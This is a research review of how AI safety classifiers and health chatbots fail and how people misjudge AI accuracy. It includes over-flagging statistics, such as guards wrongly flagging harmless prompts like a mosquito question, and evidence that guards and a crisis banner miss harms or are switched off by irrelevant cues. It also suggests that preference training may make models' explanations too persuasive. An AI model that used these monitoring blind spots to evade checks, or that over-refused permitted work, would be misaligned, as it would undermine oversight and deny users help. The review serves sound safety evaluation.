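Many guard models are language models that reply with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" is the score, and the best threshold for it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that a text is harmful, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the text has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

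flag if p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad, it rises to 0.9.

This works only if p is accurate for the texts that the guard meets in use, where harmful ones are usually rare. Training data often has a different mix. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a guard on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. It scores a text by how much better the label "unsafe" explains it than the label "safe" does:

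score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

If half of all texts are harmful, a text with any score above zero is more likely harmful than not. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, Bayes' rule implies that the score must exceed log 999, or about 6.9. Fewer than 1% of the texts that this guard rates as 90% likely to be unsafe would then be harmful. Lek and colleagues kept the standard threshold of 0.5 in their tests, partly because developers often don't know what proportion of texts will be harmful.

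False alarms also pile up when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a safety classifier screens a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 600 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.8% | 38% |

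At the low threshold, the guard wrongly flags only 5% of harmless messages, but these false alarms outnumber the harmful messages it catches by more than 50 to one. A company that has to block or review every flagged message has a strong reason to choose the high threshold, even though it lets through four times as many harmful messages. There is more reason to choose the low threshold when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it often is in medicine.

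A safety classifier can rank texts well and still miss most of the unsafe ones if its threshold is badly placed. On one set of chatbot replies, Google's small classifier ShieldGemma 2B had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91. This measure summarizes precision (the share of flagged replies that are unsafe) at every level of recall (the share of unsafe replies that are flagged). But at the standard threshold, the classifier let most of the unsafe replies through, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.26. Flagging every reply would have scored about 0.67, since roughly half were unsafe.

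A safety classifier that applies the same threshold to every kind of harm can still miss some kinds more often than others. If it tends to give one kind lower scores, it will miss more of that kind, and raising the threshold can make it miss most of them, even when the difference in scores is modest.

### Guards that are confidently wrong

Lek and colleagues compared their guard, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 others on seven sets of prompts and replies. One of their measures was the overconfident error rate, the share of all test cases that a guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but it had a substantially higher overconfident error rate than LLaDA-Guard and a higher average calibration error (13.8 percentage points against 8.8).

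Another measure in the comparison, log loss, penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the guard gave to the correct label. A guard that gave every text a 50% chance of being unsafe would have a log loss of 0.69. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had a log loss of 1.69 even though most of its verdicts were right, probably because it gave some wrong verdicts with near-total confidence.

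The overconfident error rate counts false alarms as well as misses, and some strong guards raise many false alarms. On harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, the largest Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 20%, WildGuard, another strong classifier, flagged 23%, and LLaDA-Guard flagged 12%. The researchers also paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged the same replies 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompts, compared with 6 points for LLaDA-Guard. Some of Qwen3Guard's confident errors are therefore probably false alarms, which would not let harm through. The comparison also comes from the developers of LLaDA-Guard, which did best in it.

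A system that sends only a guard's uncertain verdicts to human reviewers will miss confident errors of either kind. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) tested how well this kind of filter works. A small language model was trained to recognize toxic comments on 160,000 examples. It misjudged 5.35% of 20,000 new comments, and its calibration error was only 1.3 points. Setting aside the least confident 30% of its verdicts cut the error rate on the rest to 0.75%.

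These averages hid worse results for comments that mentioned an identity group. The calibration error was 1 point for comments that named no group, but 4 to 14 points for the eight groups in the test. The error rate for comments that mentioned white people was about 20 points higher than for comments that named no group, and the gap was still 11 points after the filter removed the least confident 30% of predictions. For comments about Muslims, women or men, the gap shrank to less than 4 points.

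Many of the remaining mistakes were false alarms with high toxicity scores. The model gave the harmless remark "His skin is white like the Clintons" a 91% chance of being toxic. Training that put more weight on small groups improved the ranking of comments but made some of these mistakes more extreme. After it, the model scored 3.8% of harmless comments about white people above 99%, up from none. Raising the threshold couldn't solve this because some toxic comments had the same scores.

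Surana tested one small model, and only 276 of the test comments counted as mentioning white people. The study also provides more evidence about false alarms than about misses. A harmful comment that the model confidently called safe would pass the filter for the same reason, but the false-alarm results don't show how often that happens.

### Which harms guards miss

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of guards by type of harm. The researchers collected more than 150 published safety policies, from platform rules to government regulations, and used language models to write over 100,000 examples that broke or respected specific rules. Half of the examples were unsafe. Across 19 guards, average precision on social media content was 0.70 and average recall was 0.48, so about 30% of the alarms were false and the guards missed 52% of the unsafe content. The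 researchers call this a conservative bias, meaning that the guards raise fewer false alarms but miss more unsafe content.

The average includes several guards that flagged almost nothing, but some of the best ones tended to flag too much. WildGuard caught between 85% and 88% of the unsafe social media content, but its F1 scores imply that about a third of its alarms were false. This is consistent with its performance on the mosquito question and others like it. Whether a guard tends to miss unsafe content or flag safe content seems to depend heavily on its developer's choices.

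Most of the evidence suggests that guards miss fewer of the common harms than of the rarer ones. This counts against claim (b), about missed errors, if we use how common a task is as a proxy for how much people trust AI with it. For content covered by Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for misrepresenting one's identity. Kang and colleagues describe hate speech as a common risk category, but they did not measure how often each category occurs in use.

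Newer guards may be losing some of their advantage on hate speech. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, average F1 on the Instagram categories rose from 0.29 to 0.61, with the largest gains in neglected categories such as misinformation (from 0.05 to 0.69). But F1 on hate speech fell from a peak of 0.78 in the third version to 0.73 in the fourth. Hate speech was still easier to catch than misinformation, so it isn't a blind spot, but the drop suggests that improving detection in neglected categories may weaken it in others.

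Guards may also be more dependable where a miss would do more harm. Kang and colleagues altered unsafe examples to try to evade five of the strongest guards. In the set based on the EU AI Act, the guards caught a larger share of the altered examples when they involved practices the law bans outright than when they involved risks it regulates less strictly. This pattern would reduce the harm from misses, but an evaluation that weighted every miss equally would overlook it. The result covers only one of the eight domains. And because the researchers included only examples that all five guards had caught in unaltered form, it doesn't show that guards miss fewer severe harms in ordinary use.

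### The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health

Tests of safety classifiers rarely use a product as the public sees it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the public version of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, two days after its launch in January 2026. The product includes an automatic safeguard for people in crisis, a banner headed "Help is available" that links to a US suicide helpline.

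Clinicians wrote each case in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers then made 16 variants of each version by varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether a friend or relative made a misleading comment.

In one case, a 27-year-old reported weeks of suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message had no laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, and the study's physicians rated both versions equally severe. The written answers were better than the banner, as all 32 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable.

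The researchers then looked at 224 responses to 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only four of the vignettes, and none of the 160 responses to the other 10 included it. It appeared for one of the six vignettes in which the patient had identified a method. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Gizmodo that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk".

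The evidence for an inversion is weak. The banner appeared for three of the eight vignettes without an identified method, so the difference would nearly disappear if a single vignette had followed the other group's pattern. The evidence of inconsistency is much stronger. Adding only reassuring but irrelevant results made the banner disappear from all 16 responses, and for most vignettes it didn't appear in any variant.

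The worry for oversight is that normal test results could act as a shared cue, reassuring the patient as well as switching off the banner. The patient would then be less likely to seek help just when the automatic prompt to do so disappeared. But the study had no patients, so it can't show how anyone would have reacted. Ramaswamy and colleagues make the related point that people can't learn when to rely on a safeguard if its behavior is unpredictable.

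### Emergencies rated as less urgent

The same study also tested triage, the judgment of how soon a patient needs care. The chatbot's own answer can be wrong here, so the results bear more on claim (a), about error rates, than on how well a monitor performs. But triage is structured like a safety classifier's task, because the chatbot has to decide whether the signs of danger are strong enough to raise an alarm.

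Each response had to recommend one of four levels of care, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately. On cases that three physicians had classed as clear emergencies, 33 of 64 responses (52%) recommended a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead. The 64 responses came from only four vignettes covering two conditions. The table shows how many responses rated each one too low.

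| Condition | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The 16 variants of each vignette describe the same illness, so they are more like repeated measurements than separate emergencies. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Without the asthma cases, the error rate would be 5 in 32, or 16%.

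The chatbot's explanations suggest how the asthma errors arose. It described the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In contrast, it identified every case of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection in a further 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot identifies classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is likely to develop.

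If a familiar condition is one that is a textbook emergency, these results count against the idea that errors are more common on familiar topics. But asthma is also familiar, especially to someone who has recovered from many attacks, and that person may readily accept that a new attack can wait. With two conditions in one group and four in the other, the study can't separate these two meanings of familiarity.

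Comments from friends and relatives also had an effect in borderline vignettes, where two adjacent levels of urgency were both acceptable. A misleading comment, such as a friend's remark that the problem was nothing serious, raised the share of responses that changed level from 3.3% to 13.3%. The comments had no significant effect on clear cases. Reassurance could sway the patient and the chatbot at once, which would make it another shared cue. The harm in the test was small, though, because only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a comment stayed within the acceptable range.

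### The dispute over the 52% figure

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to DHInsights, the company argues that people are meant to use ChatGPT Health in a conversation, adding details in reply to follow-up questions, while the study allowed only one message. Long conversations can strain safeguards in other ways, but the objection is fair for triage, because the researchers' prompt told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. The researchers reply that real patients will describe their symptoms less clearly than clinicians do, so performance in use is unlikely to be better.

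Neither side's argument settles the matter without a test of real conversations. The stakes are considerable because many people consult the chatbot when they can't easily check its advice. According to OpenAI figures reported by DHInsights, roughly 70% of health conversations happen outside normal clinic hours.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed criticism in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one variant of each original vignette instead of all 16. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer separately. When the models answered in prose, two other language models converted the advice to the four-level scale.

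| Question and answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, prose | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, prose | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84% | 21% |

The last column covers the same four vignettes as the 52% figure. With the patient's wording, changing only the answer format lowered the rate from 50% to 21%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that there is no stable headline rate, and that much of the measured failure depends on how testers request and score answers.

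Every prose answer that counted as a miss fell into the category for care within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't measure them. This advice counted as an error on the scoring scale, although a person who followed it might well reach the hospital in time.

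The format can also create errors in the opposite direction. In an earlier experiment, the team wrote its own asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers but chose the emergency letter only four times. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in all 25 prose answers and never chose the letter. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. The team first concluded from such results that natural conversation fixes triage errors, but withdrew that general claim after prose did worse on the original vignettes.

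The criticism also has limits. Each format produced a new answer, so the experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the scale records it. One physician checked a small sample of the answers and thought the advice to seek care within a day or two was appropriate for the asthma case with symptoms only. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in such cases, so part of the dispute is about medicine rather than AI.

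Fraile Navarro and colleagues also suggest comparing their results with ChatGPT Health's answers to the same single variants, one in four of which it rated too low. This comparison understates the product's errors. On asthma with symptoms only, it uses the one variant of 16 that ChatGPT Health got right. ChatGPT Health rated the other 15 too low, so its trouble with that case was consistent, whatever the correct label should be.

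The team also did not test the crisis banner or ChatGPT Health itself, which was not available in their region. Their results weaken the 52% figure as an estimate of how often AI misses emergencies, but they don't affect the findings about the banner. Those findings record only whether the banner appeared, so they don't depend on a four-level scale.

On the same vignettes, OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool for clinicians, underestimated the urgency of 12.5% of emergencies. The rate was 25% when it saw only symptoms and zero when test results were included. ChatGPT Health changed within months of the test. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI's free default model now matched its most advanced ones on the company's own health evaluations. In July, OpenAI began offering a new version of ChatGPT Health to users across the United States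 (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The January results are therefore better evidence of how a safeguard can fail than of how the current product behaves.

### Confidence in psychiatric triage

A larger study of psychiatric emergencies, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower miss rate. It used 112 vignettes, written with the help of language models, that covered 28 combinations of illness and risk at four levels of urgency. Each chatbot received one long message with all the relevant facts and chose an urgency level. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergency cases too low, or 5.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). The rate was 8.1% for cases that at least three quarters of their clinician raters called emergencies.

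The chatbots also rated their confidence in each answer, and all 23 missed emergencies were rated high confidence. But 95.6% of all the ratings were high, so about 22 of the 23 would have been rated high even if confidence had no connection with correctness. This suggests that the ratings were nearly useless. The reported figures imply that at least 44% of the high-confidence answers were wrong, mostly because they recommended more urgent care than the case required. A reviewer who checked only the answers without a high rating would have seen none of the missed emergencies.

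Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 overstated the urgency of the case. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more, which is the trade-off a threshold creates. Further analysis supported this reading, because the chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. When the researchers redrew those lines for each chatbot and applied them to new messages about the same cases, accuracy improved without any loss in detecting emergencies.

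The form of the answer mattered less in this study than in the dispute over ChatGPT Health. When the chatbots gave a one-sentence recommendation without seeing the four-level scale, they missed 3.8% of emergencies. Each test was a single message sent directly to the underlying model, so the study did not test crisis banners or other safeguards that a consumer product may add.

An AI model that often overestimates danger can still miss emergencies. In many of the missed cases, the chatbot recognized that the patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves, but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because the patient had no active suicidal intent, was not violent or lacked some other standard sign of an emergency. ChatGPT Health reasoned similarly about the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences. Relatives deciding whether to call an ambulance may look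 for the same signs and be reassured by their absence. If so, the chatbot would be reassuring the people most ready to believe it, but neither study examined what anyone did with the advice.

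## Where people expect AI to be right

In studies of safety classifiers and triage chatbots, researchers choose the cases in advance. In ordinary use, people tend to ask a model the questions they expect it to get right. Its error rate in use therefore depends on what people believe about it as well as on what it can do.

### A better model that does worse

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put this into a formula. Let h(x|f) be the share of use that question x makes up when people choose what to ask model f, and let t(x) be 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

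performance in use = Σ h(x|f) × t(x)

They call h the human deployment distribution. A benchmark uses the same mix of questions for every model, but h can change with the model. Improving a model raises t on some questions but may also encourage people to ask others that it still can't answer.

In one example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn before it. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of these three kinds. The user sees that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets no wrong answers. The stronger model looks good at mathematics in general, so the user gives it all 300 questions, and a third of its answers are wrong.

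The stronger model also gives 200 right answers instead of 100. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the user is equally well off with either model, and if it does more harm, the user is better off with the weaker one.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for almost any pair of models in which one answers everything the other can. The only conditions are that the stronger model makes some mistakes and the weaker one gets something right. But the proof allows people to choose their questions in the worst possible way, so it doesn't show that reversals are likely. How likely they are depends on how people form their beliefs.

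### Judging a model by one answer

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments and did not name the models.

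For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers focused on pairs where it was likely to. They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when an answer would change expectations, with an AUROC of 0.81. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Some reasonable inferences turned out to be wrong. People who saw a model correctly track which positions three football players had swapped became more confident that it could solve an almost identical puzzle. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solved the first puzzle but failed the second. In a small side study on chemistry and logic questions, people predicted other people's answers better than they predicted a language model's.

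The researchers then measured how well people's expectations fitted eight models. For each question, let y be 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let b be the chance that people gave it of being right. The score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where α is how much more a wrong answer counts than a right one. The average is divided by its highest possible value, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Each α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1, and 99% when α is 99. The table shows four of the eight models.

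| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

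This is weak evidence for a reversal. At 99%, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. GPT-4 still led at 90%, and on a second measure it led even at 95%. The BERT model estimated each belief from a single earlier answer, so nobody in the study decided whether to use GPT-4.

At 99%, making fewer mistakes also barely improves a model's score. If a model is right 80% of the time, its wrong answers still carry about 96% of the weight, so the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions it got wrong. By that reading, people gave each of the eight models roughly a 61% to 63% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. GPT-4 was slightly worse than the others per mistake, but it could have done less harm in total because it made fewer mistakes.

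The similarity of these figures is more worrying for oversight. For every model, people expected a right answer more than half the time on the questions it got wrong.

### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

People may mispredict how well AI will perform because they judge it as they would judge a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and people solved 67%. ChatGPT did no worse on the problems that people found hard, but participants expected it to. A problem's difficulty for humans affected their predictions for ChatGPT about half as strongly as their predictions for a person.

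Participants also judged ChatGPT by its results as if it were a person. Their expectations fell more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and rose more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. Someone who has watched a model solve a difficult problem may therefore trust it too much with simple ones.

A second experiment showed how this can affect reliance. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a task to a person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard tasks, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy tasks and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard tasks. But when the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything. When the researchers presented it as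 a "black box", only 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. About 900 current or expectant parents saw real answers that missed the point of the question. Some were reasonable misunderstandings, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user wanted to know which brand to buy. Others were equally useless but much stranger. The strange errors reduced trust by 75% more than the reasonable ones. Of the parents who saw strange errors, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones.

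This suggests one way trust could survive where monitors are weak. Plausible errors reduce users' trust in an AI system less than absurd ones do, even when users know that the answer is no help. An error the user never notices doesn't reduce trust. The experiment did not test unnoticed errors, because the parents could see that the answers were useless.

Newer evidence on errors in easy and hard tasks is less clear. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of ten tasks, either those with the simplest diagrams or those with the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it got right.

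The average bid fell as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy tasks did not lower it significantly more than errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25). Errors on easy tasks did lower people's stated expectations of AI more, so in this experiment a larger drop in expectations did not come with a clearly larger drop in reliance.

The bids also changed less than the tool's record did. If the tool had kept failing at the same rate, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, but bids fell by only 6 cents. This comparison is rough because success also depended on how well participants wrote their instructions.

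### No safe level of difficulty

People's expectations would do less harm if models made no mistakes below some level of difficulty. Lexin Zhou and colleagues looked for such a level in OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models and the open model BLOOM, in a study published in *Nature* in 2024. The models were less accurate on tasks that people consider difficult, but they also made mistakes on simple ones, according to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a news release on the study from Universitat Politècnica de València. One of the researchers describes this as the absence of a "safe zone".

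People checking the AI's answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, even on tasks they recognized as difficult and when they could choose "I'm not sure". According to Universitat Politècnica de València, the researchers conclude that users can't be relied on to catch these errors at any level of difficulty.

If people trust AI more on easy tasks, the study is evidence against claim (a), that errors are more common where trust is high. Models did better on easy tasks, so people were right to expect more of them there, but it is dangerous to assume that doing better makes them safe to rely on. Unlike ChatGPT on the school mathematics problems, these models did worse on the harder tasks, so people's intuitions about difficulty are sometimes a useful guide.

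Newer models in the study improved mainly on difficult tasks, so a larger share of their remaining errors could be on easy tasks, where people don't expect them. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 easy questions and 60 of 100 hard ones wrong, and its successor gets 10 and 30 wrong. The total falls from 70 errors to 40, but the share that are on easy questions rises from 14% to 25%.

The newer models were also less likely to avoid a question. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher commenting on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that they tended to give plausible but incorrect answers instead. Users usually won't notice such an error, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere.

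OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar problems. Newer models have since replaced both, but performance is still uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading systems as "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but still fail at some basic tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats users' ignorance of where a model is weak as a separate problem. Weak spots do less damage if people know where they are, but a model may answer one prompt correctly and fail on another that looks much the same.

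A model's own confidence could help people find its likely errors, though less so on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 popular models and found that they were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A person who relied on the models' confidence would trust them too much on hard tasks, where people may already be more careful.

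### What people read into wording and length

Once a model has answered, people can also judge it by its explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in an answer with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gave to that answer. The 301 participants saw a question with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's probability. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when participants read the model's normal explanations.

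| Model and type of question | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were a useful sign of which answers might be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of this information. People were only slightly better than chance at identifying the wrong answers.

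They also overestimated the models' accuracy, probably in part because of the choice of questions. The researchers balanced high-confidence and low-confidence questions as far as they could, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would expect too much of these models. This is less of a problem for the AUROCs, which would not change if everyone's confidence were lower by the same amount.

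Knowing the topic didn't clearly help. For GPT-3.5, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and there was no good evidence of a real difference. Because knowledge was self-rated and few participants were experts, the result is weak evidence about specialists.

A further experiment varied the model's stated certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). People were more confident when the model expressed more certainty or gave a longer explanation, but the extra text did not help them spot wrong answers. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have led models to write explanations that are too convincing, which would fit the biases found in reward models.

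The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by looking only at responses where the two already matched, such as those that used "not sure" for an answer to which the model assigned a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer was doubtful did little to help people who had no better answer. The benefit might be larger in ordinary use, where people can look up answers they doubt.

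A more confident tone is not always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a plain tone, with neither hedges nor phrases such as "undoubtedly", changed beliefs the most. Emphatic responses also moved beliefs towards the AI's position, but they led fewer people to switch sides. The researchers noticed that the language model wrote in the plain tone by default, so the most persuasive style was close to the one users normally see.

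On the factual claims, the AI in this experiment was always right, and people's accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. The experiment therefore shows which style persuades people, but not whether that style also makes them accept more errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas providing sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

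Showing an AI's uncertainty can even discourage people from checking its answers, if they treat the display itself as a check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on different ways to display uncertainty. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors. A "relation-level" display led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They did not agree with the AI more often, but they said they relied on it more, including on its uncertainty information. The drop in clicks and searches is more direct evidence of greater reliance than what they said.

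### Whether expectations have become more accurate

The main results on how people generalize and read explanations come from studies of models that are now several generations old. People have had more practice with AI since then, and in a representative US survey of 1,503 people from May 2025, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). But people who know this may still not know which answers to doubt.

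In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's confidence over many trials and became better at judging when it was right, even when the researchers had reversed the signal so that high confidence went with wrong answers. This is encouraging because it means people don't have to take an AI's confidence at face value. But the learning required the relationship between confidence and accuracy to stay the same from one trial to the next.

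Experience with AI doesn't always correct mistaken beliefs about it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how 2,691 people used chatbots for short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. People expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds on average, and on the easier tasks it made them 10 seconds slower. People who had done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, while people who had started without it chose it for 27.7%. Those who had started with AI also became more mistaken about how much time it saved.

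These results concern time and effort, so they don't show that people overestimated the chatbot's accuracy. On the easier tasks, people said they would use AI 20% of the time, while a separate group given the actual choice used it 38% of the time. An evaluator who asked people what they use AI for could therefore underestimate how many easy questions it gets.

Feedback on whether answers were right seems to help people adjust their trust in AI more than practice does. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this in open-ended conversations with AI systems. People who learned the right answers adjusted their trust to the system's reliability, while those who didn't showed no significant adjustment, even to models that were consistently wrong. In the final trials without feedback, the models changed people's minds 89% of the time when people started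 out unsure, and 44% of the time in a separate experiment where people started out confident.

These experiments did not support the idea that a good record makes people easier to mislead later, but people without feedback did not lose trust in a bad system. Even feedback may not be enough. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that feedback can leave a person's belief unchanged, move it too little, or change what the person says about the AI without changing how much they rely on it.

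Outside an experiment, errors that both monitors and users miss are the least likely to produce feedback. A hunter who acts on a wrong season date and never learns it was wrong has reason to count the answer as a success and ask the same way next year.

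## What people check and what they miss

People who expect an AI system to be right may still check its work, but checking protects them only to the extent that it catches the system's errors.

### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. Two of the agent's programs were correct. Two failed the automatic tests that participants had to pass before moving on, and a comment pointed out the problem. The other two had a silent defect, meaning they passed the tests but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

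In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The table shows how the other 43 got through.

| What the participant did | Defects left in |
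|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Without the four defects that people recognized, the miss rate was 39 of 71, or 55%. Few of these misses came from simply accepting the agent's work. In 37 of the 43 cases, the participant did more than the required tests, so a study that recorded only whether people checked would have overlooked most of the failures. The raters misled by RLHF-trained models also put in the effort, but their usual checks didn't expose the errors.

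Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defective programs they handed in (79%). They were about as confident in the programs they had fixed. Average confidence was highest on the refund task (4.5), where they fixed 9 of 12 defects, but it was still 4.1 on a timetable task where they fixed only 1 of 12.

People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide to whether they had caught a defect. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and left the other in, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task they fixed. They also spent longer on the tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

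### After a visible failure

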